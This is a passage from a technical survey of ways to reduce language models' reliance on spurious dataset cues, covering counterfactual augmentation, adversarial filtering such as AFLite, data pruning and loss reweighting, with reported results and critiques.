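| RoBERTa | 500 original | 91.6 | 85.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 87.4 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

With all 1,000 items, the gap between easy and hard instances disappears for both models. For BERT, this is mostly because accuracy fell 9.2 points on the easy instances, while it rose 2.5 on the hard ones. By the rule given earlier, this change reduces errors only if cues are useless on more than 79% of the inputs the model receives in use. RoBERTa lost 2.7 points on easy instances and gained 3.7 on hard ones, so its threshold is 42%.

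With 500 balanced items, the gains on hard instances shrink to 0.9 and 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having twice as many examples. The comparison is slightly unfair to balancing, because mirrored items repeat their choices, so 500 balanced items contain less varied text than 500 originals. When the researchers froze the models' weights and trained only a simple classifier on top, balancing at equal size raised BERT's score on hard instances by 2.7 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 1.8.

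There is also some direct evidence that BERT relied less on the cues after balanced training. The researchers measured how strongly its score responded to small changes in each word's representation. After balanced training, the score became less sensitive to changes in several words with a productivity above 0.7, such as "mother" and "went". They found no clear trend for RoBERTa.

Balancing the data stops a model from relying on superficial cues, but it doesn't ensure that the model can solve the task properly. In Niven and Kao's warrant task, BERT stayed near chance once the cues were useless. The COPA researchers suggest that COPA is easier because a model can often solve it just by knowing which events tend to go together. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues later compared training on balanced data with meta-learning.

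### Editing a text until its label changes

Mirroring requires a wrong answer choice that a new premise could make right, and a film review has none. The equivalent for reviews is to edit the text until a different label applies. Researchers call the edited version a *counterfactual*. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to write counterfactuals for film reviews and for SNLI, an NLI dataset built from image captions. The workers had to make the new label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One of them changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Anything the edit leaves unchanged, such as the film's genre, now appears in one positive and one negative review.

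A small recurrent network trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on edited ones. When trained only on the edited reviews, it scored 62.5% on originals and 89.1% on edited ones. When trained on both, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited ones. The combined set is twice as large, but more original reviews alone would hardly have raised accuracy on edited ones by 36 points. BERT's accuracy fell much less when it was trained on one kind of review and tested on the other.

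For SNLI, workers edited the premise of each original pair to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the hypothesis. BERT fine-tuned on the original pairs did lose more than 30 points on pairs with an edited premise, but it improved substantially when trained on the combined data.

Editing the premise is safer, because the same hypothesis then appears once with each of the three labels. Editing the hypothesis can leave a cue in place. In one pair the premise describes a man with glasses, and a worker turned the contradiction "The man has no glasses" into the entailment "The man wears glasses", so the word "no" still appears only with a contradiction. Overall, though, the combined data were balanced enough that a model trained only on the hypotheses did little better than chance, whereas a hypothesis-only model had scored 69% on original SNLI.

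The drawback is the cost. Each edit took a worker about four or five minutes and cost 65 cents, and Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 in total. At 65 cents per edit, editing each of SNLI's 550,000 training pairs once would cost about $357,500, not including the cost of checking the results.

### Language models as editors

Language models can now write counterfactual edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used one to rewrite texts more freely, because minimal edits tend to be simplistic. In some settings, the generated texts improved sentiment classifiers more than counterfactuals written by people.

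A more recent method aims at particular cues. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, proceeds in four steps:

1. Rank pairs of adjacent words in SNLI's hypotheses by how well they predict a label, and sample examples that contain one of the top 20.
2. Have GPT-5 mini change a few words of each premise so that a different label applies, leaving the hypothesis as it is.
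3. Have GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each result, and discard it unless both approve.
4. Fine-tune an NLI model on the originals and their edited versions, mixed with an equal number of random SNLI examples. Draw new random examples for each pass through the data.

For instance, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" follows from a premise about two boys on a trampoline. Editing the premise to put the trampoline inside makes the same hypothesis a contradiction.

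The ranking in step 1 uses local mutual information, except that Román Jaimes takes the logarithm of the word pair's frequency:

$$\text{LF-LMI}(w,l)=\log \mathrm{count}(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

The ordinary measure ranks "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions. The new formula gives "in the" a score of about 2.2 and gives 8.3 to "nobody is", which appears only in contradictions. The new ranking is easier to interpret. But "nobody is" occurs only 1,784 times in the training data, so a model gains little overall accuracy from it. The clearest cues, which the formula finds, may not be the ones that lower the loss most.

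The model was ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT, which had already been trained on SNLI. The fine-tuning data contained 14,631 originals, the same number of edited versions, and 29,262 random examples. A separate test set contained 468 originals and their edited versions, made the same way.

| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on originals and edits | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
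| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Originals, edits and random examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Without the random examples, the model lost 5.3 points on SNLI. With them, it lost only 1.0 point and did equally well on the edited items, so giving up cues didn't cause most of the larger loss. An imbalance in the labels may explain part of it. GPT-5 mini edited premises to swap entailment and contradiction and to turn neutral pairs into one or the other, so none of the edited pairs are neutral. Only a sixth of the originals and edits together are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI.

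This choice of labels also leaves a cue in the data. "Nobody is" now appears equally often with contradiction and entailment, but never with neutral, so the phrase still rules out one of three labels. The hypothesis-only model scored 49.3% on the new test set, where the maximum is 50% because each hypothesis appears twice with different labels. It therefore labeled one of the two versions correctly for nearly 99% of the hypotheses. Creating an example with each of the other two labels for every hypothesis, as Kaushik and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

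Román Jaimes treats the share of items with both versions correct as the main result, and reads the low starting figure as a sign that the model is often right for the wrong reasons. But a model that independently got each version right 81.6% of the time would get both right 67% of the time. The observed 63.5% is only slightly lower, so this measure adds little to plain accuracy here. The gain of almost 9 points in plain accuracy is still substantial, though some of it may come from the model getting used to GPT-5 mini's premises, because GPT-5 mini edited both the training and test items. A test on HANS or another independent challenge set would help settle this.

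### Replacing events with random letters

In some tasks the answer depends only on how the parts of a text are logically connected, so the subject matter can be removed. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, use GPT-4o mini to find every event in a question, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replace it with a placeholder. A program then assigns each placeholder a random capital letter. They fine-tune a model on the rewritten questions and rewrite new questions in the same way before the model answers them. Because the letters are random, no letter can predict an answer, and because the events are gone, the model can't rely on its existing associations with husbands and alarms.

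They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about what follows from given facts and rules. The test questions describe familiar events, unlikely combinations made by swapping events, or events named with nonsense words. The table gives accuracy when the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

| Training data | Familiar | Swapped | Nonsense |
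|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original text | 99.75% | 61.50% | 71.25% |
| 100 examples, letters | 89.00% | 83.75% | 88.75% |
| 90% of the data, original text | 100.00% | 58.00% | 77.25% |
| 90% of the data, letters | 99.25% | 91.50% | 95.50% |

Training on far more examples raised scores on the swapped questions by almost 8 points with letters, but did not raise them with the original text. On familiar questions, the letters lowered scores by almost 11 points when training used 100 PrOntoQA examples. Gui and Ji state that this drop is at most about 3 points, which is true only for training on most of the data.

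Results on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, suggest that the letters do more than remove cues. After fine-tuning on most of the original data with written reasoning, the model scored 95.4% on familiar questions and 95.7% on swapped ones, so there was no sign of a cue to remove. Using the letters improved neither score. But when the model was trained on only 100 examples, the letters raised both scores by 8 to 9 points, probably because GPT-4o mini had already picked out the events, which made the questions easier to learn from.

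The method also requires a second model whenever someone asks a question, and it can't work where the meaning of the events matters. If A and B replaced "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt", nobody could tell which removed the stain.

### Averaging over edits when retraining is impossible

People who use a language model often have neither its weights nor labelled training data, but they can still edit what they give it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have an editor create one version of each input for every value of a known cue. If the cue is a person's gender, one version of a biography describes a man and the other a woman. The model makes a prediction for each version, and the final prediction is a weighted average,

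$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s\,M(x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is the version with cue value $s$, $M(x_s)$ is the probability the model gives to the label, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. The result no longer depends on the gender in the original biography, provided that the weights don't depend on it either.

The best weights are the probabilities of each cue value in the training data, given the rest of the text. With these, the average equals the probability of the label given only the part of the text that is relevant to it. But the model's predictions don't reveal these weights. Suppose a model has to tell attorneys from paralegals, and for one biography it gives "attorney" a probability of 95% in the male version and 5% in the female version. Two different training sets could have led to this:

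- Men were 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals, and the rest of the biography fits both jobs equally well. The correct probability is 50%, and each version should get half the weight.
- Men were 99.7% of the attorneys and half of the paralegals, and attorneys were more common overall. The correct probability is then about 90%, and the male version should get 95% of the weight.

Unlabelled biographies can't settle which is true, because the same texts are compatible with both.

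Matton and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first weights each version by how probable the model finds its text. These weights are the best ones if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the versions differ only in the cue. The second weights all versions equally. Under the assumptions of their theory, changing the cue shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount for every text, so equal weights rank the texts correctly by how likely they are to have the label, even if the label probabilities are wrong. A selection procedure uses the first set of weights only if the cue has a clear effect, the weights don't almost always favour the same cue value, and they fit the pattern of the model's predictions. Otherwise it uses equal weights.

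They tested the procedure on six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the cue. The other was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, with a sentence giving the user's opinion of it as the cue. They fine-tuned each model on data in which the cue was strongly linked to the label, and reversed the link in the test data. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

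| Task | Tokens used in the fine-tuning loss | No edits | Averaged edits | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | All | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | All | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

For occupations, averaging does about as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. For mathematics, averaging beats balanced fine-tuning when the loss covers all tokens, but that is the weaker way to fine-tune on balanced data. The better way scored 0.791, higher than averaging. After label-only fine-tuning, the averaged probabilities were about twice as far from the observed frequencies as those of the balanced models.

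Even without fine-tuning, the models relied on the user's opinion, scoring only 0.113 on the mathematics test. Averaging raised this to 0.609, still not much better than guessing, so the models were apparently poor judges of the solutions even when the opinion no longer influenced them. On occupations, the untuned models scored 0.762, and averaging added only 0.03.

The method requires knowing the cue and its possible values beforehand. It also needs one prediction for each value, and a way to change the cue without changing the rest of the input. A simple program could swap the opinions, but Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to change the gender in biographies.

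### How far to balance

All these methods target particular cues or a particular part of the input. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a much stricter standard. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature of the input carries any information about the label:

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\quad\text{for every feature } x_i \text{ and label } y,$$

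where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. They argue that language understanding should count as such a problem, with single words as the features, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" does appear more often in positive film reviews. But a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and works out the meaning from how the words combine. The researchers accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants reviews classified accurately. They object to it as evidence that a model understands how people express opinions.

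By this standard almost any dataset written by people contains cues, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the people who build the dataset discard a negative text containing it with probability $r$. For every positive text with the word, $1-r$ negative ones remain, so the positive share is

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

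If $r$ is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, regardless of dataset size. With 100 occurrences of the word, the excess over 50% is about half a standard error and impossible to tell from chance. With 10,000 occurrences, the same excess is more than five standard errors, so the cue is detectable even though it is no stronger.

Gardner and colleagues found many such deviations in SNLI, including for common words like "for" and "near". To see whether a model had learned them, they gave it single words as input. Words strongly linked to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the words least linked to it. Single words are very unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

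Their analysis also explains when editing texts removes cues. If the edits are independent of the words, the edited texts are balanced when about half of the edits change the label. Most word cues disappeared from the edited versions of a set of yes-or-no questions, where the typical rate of label changes was 43%, but not from edited film reviews, where every edit changed the label. Suppose 70% of the reviews containing some word are positive. If editors reverse every label and leave the word alone, only 30% of the edited reviews containing it are positive, so the word becomes a cue for the opposite label. This fits Kaushik and colleagues' finding that models trained only on edited reviews did poorly on original ones. The two cues cancel out when the original and edited reviews are combined. Independence is a strong assumption, and Gardner and colleagues recommend checking the word statistics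 during editing.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, build on this argument but come to doubt balancing itself. They first show that balancing single words is too little, with a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets the strict standard. A model could reach perfect training accuracy either by learning that "not" reverses the meaning of the next word or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorises the pairs labels "not very good" as positive, because it contains "very good", and can only guess the label of "good" on its own.

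The obvious response is to balance pairs of words too. Their next example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The last column shows the label of the copy needed to balance the pairs.

| First input | Second input | Correct label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the correct data, each input value appears once with each label, so neither input is informative on its own, but together they determine the answer. Once the copies are added, every combination appears with both labels, and no model can do better than 50%. The same happens in any dataset if the balancing covers combinations as long as the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the cues and still leave enough to learn.

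This argument is weaker when part of the input should never determine the answer by itself. Balanced COPA balances every combination of words within the two choices, but a model can still learn from how the choices relate to the premise. A film review has no such part, because the words that carry the cues also express the opinion.

Their other objection is that many of these associations are worth knowing. People usually leave much of the context unsaid, so a reader has to assume what is normally true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A person asked who the president of the United States is will name the current one, although the right answer would be different if the question were about 2019 or a television series. Such defaults are sometimes wrong, but a model trained on data without them would have no basis for an answer when the context is missing. Schwartz and Stanovsky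 make an exception for social stereotypes, which they see good reason to keep a model from learning.

Instead of more balancing, they recommend training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They also suggest fine-tuning on few or no examples, so that a model sees fewer of a dataset's cues. The prompted RoBERTa's failures on HANS suggest that this may not be enough on its own.

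They concede that balancing, by adding or filtering out examples, removes some cues and can make models generalise better, but they object to the goal of removing every cue this way.

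## Filtering out examples that a weak model can predict

Researchers can also balance a dataset by deleting examples, which requires no new text. *Adversarial filtering* doesn't require them to specify the cues. They use a cue-only model, or another model too simple to do the task properly, to predict the labels. If the model predicts an example's label correctly, the example may well contain a cue, so they remove the example or replace part of it.

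### Replacing wrong answers that are easy to spot

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, developed the method while building a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the beginning of a video caption, such as a woman sitting down at a piano on stage, and asks which of four endings comes next. The right ending usually comes from the real caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Machine-written text has habits of its own, so the researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and searched for nine that a classifier could not tell from the real one. The search holds nine endings at a time and repeats three steps:

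1. Split the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the classifier on the training captions to recognise real endings.
3. For each test caption, find the wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one. Replace two of them with unused endings that get higher scores.

The classifier combined four simple models of style, which used features such as length, word choice and the probability a language model assigned to the text. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed endings that were gibberish or that they preferred to the real one.

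The best model tested at the time scored 59.2% on the finished questions, compared with 88% for people. But a model that saw only the endings still scored 43.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle cues probably remained.

BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG, and 74.8% without the captions. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reran the filter with BERT as the classifier to find out why. BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75% on SWAG's original candidate endings, but it fell below 30% on endings written by GPT, a stronger language model. The filter can only choose among the candidates it gets, so it can't remove a cue that the classifier detects in nearly all of them.

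HellaSwag uses the stronger generator and BERT as the filter. BERT scored 47.3% on it and people scored 95.6%. Other models also did badly, including one that fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3%, so the filter did more than exploit quirks of BERT. Yet Chandak and colleagues' small language model could answer most HellaSwag questions from the endings alone. Zellers and colleagues had expected later models to find cues that BERT missed, and recommended rebuilding such benchmarks as models improve.

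### Filtering on fixed embeddings

SWAG's filter needs a supply of replacement answers, and it retrains its classifier in every round, which is slow with a model the size of BERT. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) avoids both problems by deleting whole examples and training only linear classifiers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed it and tried it on more datasets. It works as follows:

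1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use this warm-up model to turn each remaining example into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the layer before the output. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training set of fixed size and a held-out set. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the embedding, and record its predictions on the held-out examples. Do this for many random splits, typically 64.
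3. Give each example $i$ a predictability score,

$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{\text{number of correct held-out predictions for } i}{\text{number of held-out predictions for } i}.$$

4. Remove the $k$ examples with the highest scores, but only those that score at least a threshold $\tau$.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop when fewer than $k$ examples reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

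Suppose an example appears in the held-out set 16 times and the classifiers predict its label correctly 12 times. Its score is 12/16 = 0.75. If the threshold is 0.75, the algorithm removes the example, provided its score is among the $k$ highest. With 11 correct predictions, the example would score 0.69 and stay at least until the next round, when every remaining example gets a new score.

The average score over the remaining examples $S$ is the accuracy to expect from a linear classifier on held-out data. An ideal filter would therefore solve

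$$\min_{S\subset D,\;|S|\ge n}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\tilde p(i),$$

where $D$ is the original dataset and $n$ is the smallest acceptable size. Since the scores change with $S$, this would mean trying an astronomical number of subsets. AFLite instead removes whatever is most predictable at the moment.

Removing examples in small slices also keeps the filter from deleting too many with the same label. Suppose a word appears in 70 positive and 30 negative examples, and nothing else predicts the label. The classifiers label all 100 positive, so the 70 positive ones get high scores. Deleting all 70 at once would leave the word only in negative examples, making it a cue for the negative label. Deleting ten at a time leaves 30 of each after four rounds, and the classifiers can no longer use the word. Le Bras and colleagues tried a version of the filter with one model and one pass on SNLI,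 and it left an easier dataset. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on it, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

They also tested AFLite on artificial data with a planted cue. The points lay in concentric circles and the label depended on the circle, so no straight line could separate the classes. Three quarters of the points also had extra features that revealed the label. With the circles far apart, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a nonlinear classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the circles close together, the nonlinear classifier lost 13 percentage points, so filtering can also make the task harder for a model that can learn the intended rule.

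### What AFLite removed from WinoGrande

WinoGrande consists of pairs of fill-in-the-blank sentences that are nearly identical, except that a changed word reverses the answer. In one pair, a monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found the ___ "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. Matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved gives the answer, even though no single word reveals it.

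AFLite removed this pair. A filter based on word counts would probably have missed the pattern, because it lies in how the words relate. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the two filters by measuring how far apart the embeddings of the two answers lay along their main direction of variation. The distance (a KL divergence) was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after randomly deleting examples, 2.42 after the word-count filter and 0.12 after AFLite. The comparison is biased towards AFLite, though, because AFLite works on the same embeddings.

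The filter cut about 47,000 questions to 12,282, and about a third of the remaining questions had lost their partner. The pairs served the same purpose as mirrored instances, so removing one question from a pair undoes a balance the writers had deliberately created.

The scores also became less reliable as filtering removed questions. Each classifier trained on 10,000 questions, so a question was in the held-out set in about 50 of the 64 splits at the start but only about 12 near the end.

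### Filtered examples as training data

One reason to filter is to get a better training set. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI's 550,000 training examples down to 182,000. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on the filtered set, the full set and a random subset of 182,000 examples. The table gives each model's accuracy on the HANS items where word overlap points to the wrong answer. The hypotheses in these items are made from any words of the premise (lexical overlap), an unbroken stretch of it (subsequence) or a complete phrase in it (constituent). The figures after ± are standard deviations over five training runs.

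| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 examples | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 21.7 ± 7.1 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 13.8 ± 2.9 |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1 ± 3.5 | 46.3 ± 6.0 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |

Removing a random two thirds of the data lowers all three scores. The filtered subset beats the random one by 25 to 38 points, so the choice of examples clearly matters. Filtering's gain over the full data is most certain for subsequences, at about six standard errors. For constituents, the gain is only about two standard errors because the runs differed so much.

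Even after filtering, the model scored below chance (50%) on two of the three kinds of item, so on those it still followed the cue more often than not. The table also covers only items whose correct answer is non-entailment, and a model that had become less likely to answer "entailment" in general would score higher on them too. Ruling this out requires the scores on the other half of HANS, where the correct answer is entailment.

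Filtering changed accuracy little on most other tests. Accuracy on sentences that depend on who did what to whom fell from 72.6% to 69.9%, a loss about as certain as the gain on lexical overlap. It fell by 1.5 points on inputs with distracting text added and by 0.3 on inputs with typing errors. Accuracy on logic and on word meaning rose by less than a point each. On items that need knowledge of the world, the filtered data raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.9%, but the random subset raised it to 56.4%, so the filter probably did not cause that gain.

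The results were better on Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool NLI models in three rounds of increasing difficulty. After further fine-tuning on each round's training data, the model first trained on filtered SNLI was ahead by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points. The researchers did not repeat these runs with different seeds, so the smallest difference may be noise.

### Filtered examples as a harder benchmark

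The other reason to filter is to make the test harder. To do this, Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI further, to 92,000 training examples, and also filtered the evaluation items.

| Model or people | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains only about 4 points of RoBERTa's 30-point fall in accuracy, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% on the original items when trained on a random 92,000 examples. But the filter deletes examples that classifiers built on RoBERTa's embeddings get right, so a large fall was almost guaranteed. The size of the fall therefore doesn't measure how much of RoBERTa's original accuracy came from cues.

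The fall in score also depends on which model supplies the embeddings. RoBERTa scored 71.4% on the set filtered with BERT's embeddings and 78.9% on the set filtered with an older model's. A benchmark built this way is hardest for models that resemble the one used for filtering, so it may not compare different kinds of model fairly.

The hypothesis-only score is better evidence that the filter removed cues, because the hypothesis alone should not determine the answer. The score is 48.5%, still well above one third. Some of that excess may come from uneven labels, since the filtered set has many more neutral examples than contradictions.

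Human accuracy fell by 10 points, which suggests that doubtful examples make up a larger share of the filtered data. In one retained pair, the premise describes an older man speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech is labelled neutral, though many readers would call it entailment. Like the hard subsets described earlier, a filtered dataset may have a higher share of mislabelled examples.

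### What filtering throws away

The filter also removes examples that are easy for good reasons. One example it removed from SNLI pairs a premise about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand with the hypothesis "A man smiles." Recognizing that the hypothesis follows is what the task requires. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but AFLite cannot avoid it, because a linear classifier's success doesn't show whether the embedding captured a cue or the meaning of the sentences. Better embeddings contain more of the meaning, so a stronger filter may remove more of what a model should learn.

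Filtering also makes the training set smaller and less varied. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, down to 40% of its size, a model trained on the remaining images scored 10.4% on a set of unusual photographs. That was better than the 8.5% from training on a random 40%, but only about half the 20.6% from training on the full collection. Sakaguchi and colleagues avoided this loss by testing on questions that passed the filter and putting the rejected ones back into the training set. The best model trained on 40,938 questions, about 31,000 of which the filter had rejected, and scored 79.1% on WinoGrande's filtered test questions, compared with 94.0% for people.

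It is also unclear how many examples to delete. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues, as Schwartz and Stanovsky do in their case against full balancing, that deleting examples until a cue is independent of the label may not work.

Deleting the examples may not help once a network has trained on them. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks on data with a few examples containing the cue, then continued training for equally long without those examples. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the cue about as much as before.

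### Removing difficult examples instead

*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) recommends nearly the opposite, removing the hardest examples. It tests this mostly on images, but also on MNLI.

In their main experiment, they added a line as a cue to only 100 images (0.2% of the training set), all from one class. They first trained a network without the line and ranked the images by how far its predictions were from the correct label early in training. When the 100 hardest images had the line, adding it to images of another class made the trained network misclassify almost all of them. When the 100 easiest images had it, the network made almost no such errors.

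This difference arises because the network soon learns to recognise the object in an easy image, after which using the line would reduce the error only a little, whereas in a hard image the line remains the simplest way to lower the loss. The same pattern appeared in a face classifier whose training data included men with glasses but no women with glasses. Removing a small share of the men with glasses, chosen for being hard to classify, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not help.

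Pruning the hardest examples works without knowing what the cue is, as long as the cue is fairly weak, because the examples that contain it are then spread evenly across all levels of difficulty. A strong cue makes the examples that contain it easy, so the hardest examples are mostly ones where the cue is missing or misleading. Pruning those would remove the evidence against the cue.

MNLI is a case of this kind, with negation as the cue for contradiction. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used annotations of which examples contain a negation, and pruned only examples where the cue agrees with the label. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the model handles worst, rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. A training method that uses the same annotations but gives more weight to the group with the highest loss did slightly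 better on both measures, with 77.7% and 81.4%.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. If a strong cue lets a classifier get a difficult example right, AFLite counts the example as predictable and deletes it, as pruning would. AFLite also deletes examples whose intended features are easy to learn, but those examples do little harm according to Mulchandani and Kim's results.

Telling the two kinds of example apart requires more than one measure of difficulty. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trains two networks for this. After each pass through the data, the first network's training gives more weight to the examples that are already easy for it, so that it concentrates on the cue. The method then freezes this network and adds the logarithm of its predicted probabilities to the second network's scores during training. Because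 these scores already include the cue's contribution, the second network has to learn what the cue doesn't explain.

Each network's average loss on an example during training estimates how much the network has to memorise that example. The first network's loss measures how hard the cue is to use, and the second network's loss measures how hard the intended features are to use. The method keeps examples on which the cue fails, then fills the remaining places with examples that contain the cue. When selecting many examples, it prefers those whose intended features are easy to use, but when selecting only a few, it samples across all levels of difficulty to preserve variety.

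The researchers tested this only on four image datasets, keeping 10% of the training data. In one of them, Waterbirds, the model must tell land birds from water birds, and the background is the superficial cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 81.2% to 91.9%, but average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. A random selection with equal numbers from each group did as well, at 92.7%, so the method's advantage is that it doesn't require knowing which images contain the cue.

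Their comparisons also show that a single measure of difficulty can be unreliable. Keeping only the 10% of images whose errors were largest early in training gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds but 35.2% on MetaShift, another of the four datasets. On MetaShift, a random 10% gave 66.0% and all the data gave 73.2%. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) likewise found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

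*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses the fully trained network to find the examples on which a cue fails. It applies a fixed disturbance to each training input and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions change far more often for examples the network had to fit individually than for those it classifies by the shared cue. Giving the detected images a larger role in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the groups were known. This gain is not comparable with that of memorization-guided filtering, which is half as large, because the starting accuracies differ by 24 points on the same dataset.

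## Discounting the loss on examples that carry a cue

A milder option than deleting examples is to keep them all and change how much each one counts in the loss, so that the model learns less from examples whose answer can be predicted from the cue and more from those where the cue points to the wrong answer. Researchers have based these weights on word counts and on the predictions of a second model that has learned the cue. Recent work on chat models gets a similar effect by describing the cue in the prompt.

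### Weights from word counts

Schuster and colleagues could not afford to write a training set as balanced as their symmetric test set, so they reweighted FEVER's existing examples. Each example $i$ gets an extra weight $\alpha^{(i)}\ge 0$ on top of the usual weight of 1. For a phrase $w_j$ and a label $c$, they define the bias of the phrase as the weighted share of the claims containing it that have this label:

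$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_{i:\,w_j\in x^{(i)},\,y^{(i)}=c}\,(1+\alpha^{(i)})}{\sum_{i:\,w_j\in x^{(i)}}(1+\alpha^{(i)})}.$$

Before training the model, they look for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_{j}\max_c b_j^c+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2 .$$

FEVER has three labels, so the largest share for a phrase can't fall below one third, and it reaches one third when the phrase is equally common with all of them. The second term keeps the extra weights small. The model then trains on the reweighted loss

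$$\sum_i (1+\alpha^{(i)})\,L(x^{(i)},y^{(i)}).$$

The method adds weight to examples that break a cue, such as a supported claim containing "did not". No weight falls below 1, so all other examples are discounted only relative to these. Refuted claims account for 83% of the occurrences of "did not". If they kept a weight of 1, the remaining 17% would need an average weight of about 9.8 to bring the refuted claims' weighted share down to one third. The optimization brought it down to 35%. For the other nine of the ten strongest phrases for refuted claims, the share ended up between 30% and 35%.

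Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the newly written symmetric pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% but lowered its accuracy on FEVER's development set from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM, an older network, gained 3.4 points on the symmetric pairs and lost 4.8 on the development set. By the earlier rule for weighing gains against losses, reweighting reduces BERT's errors if more than a third of the inputs in use resemble the symmetric pairs, and ESIM's if more than 59% do.

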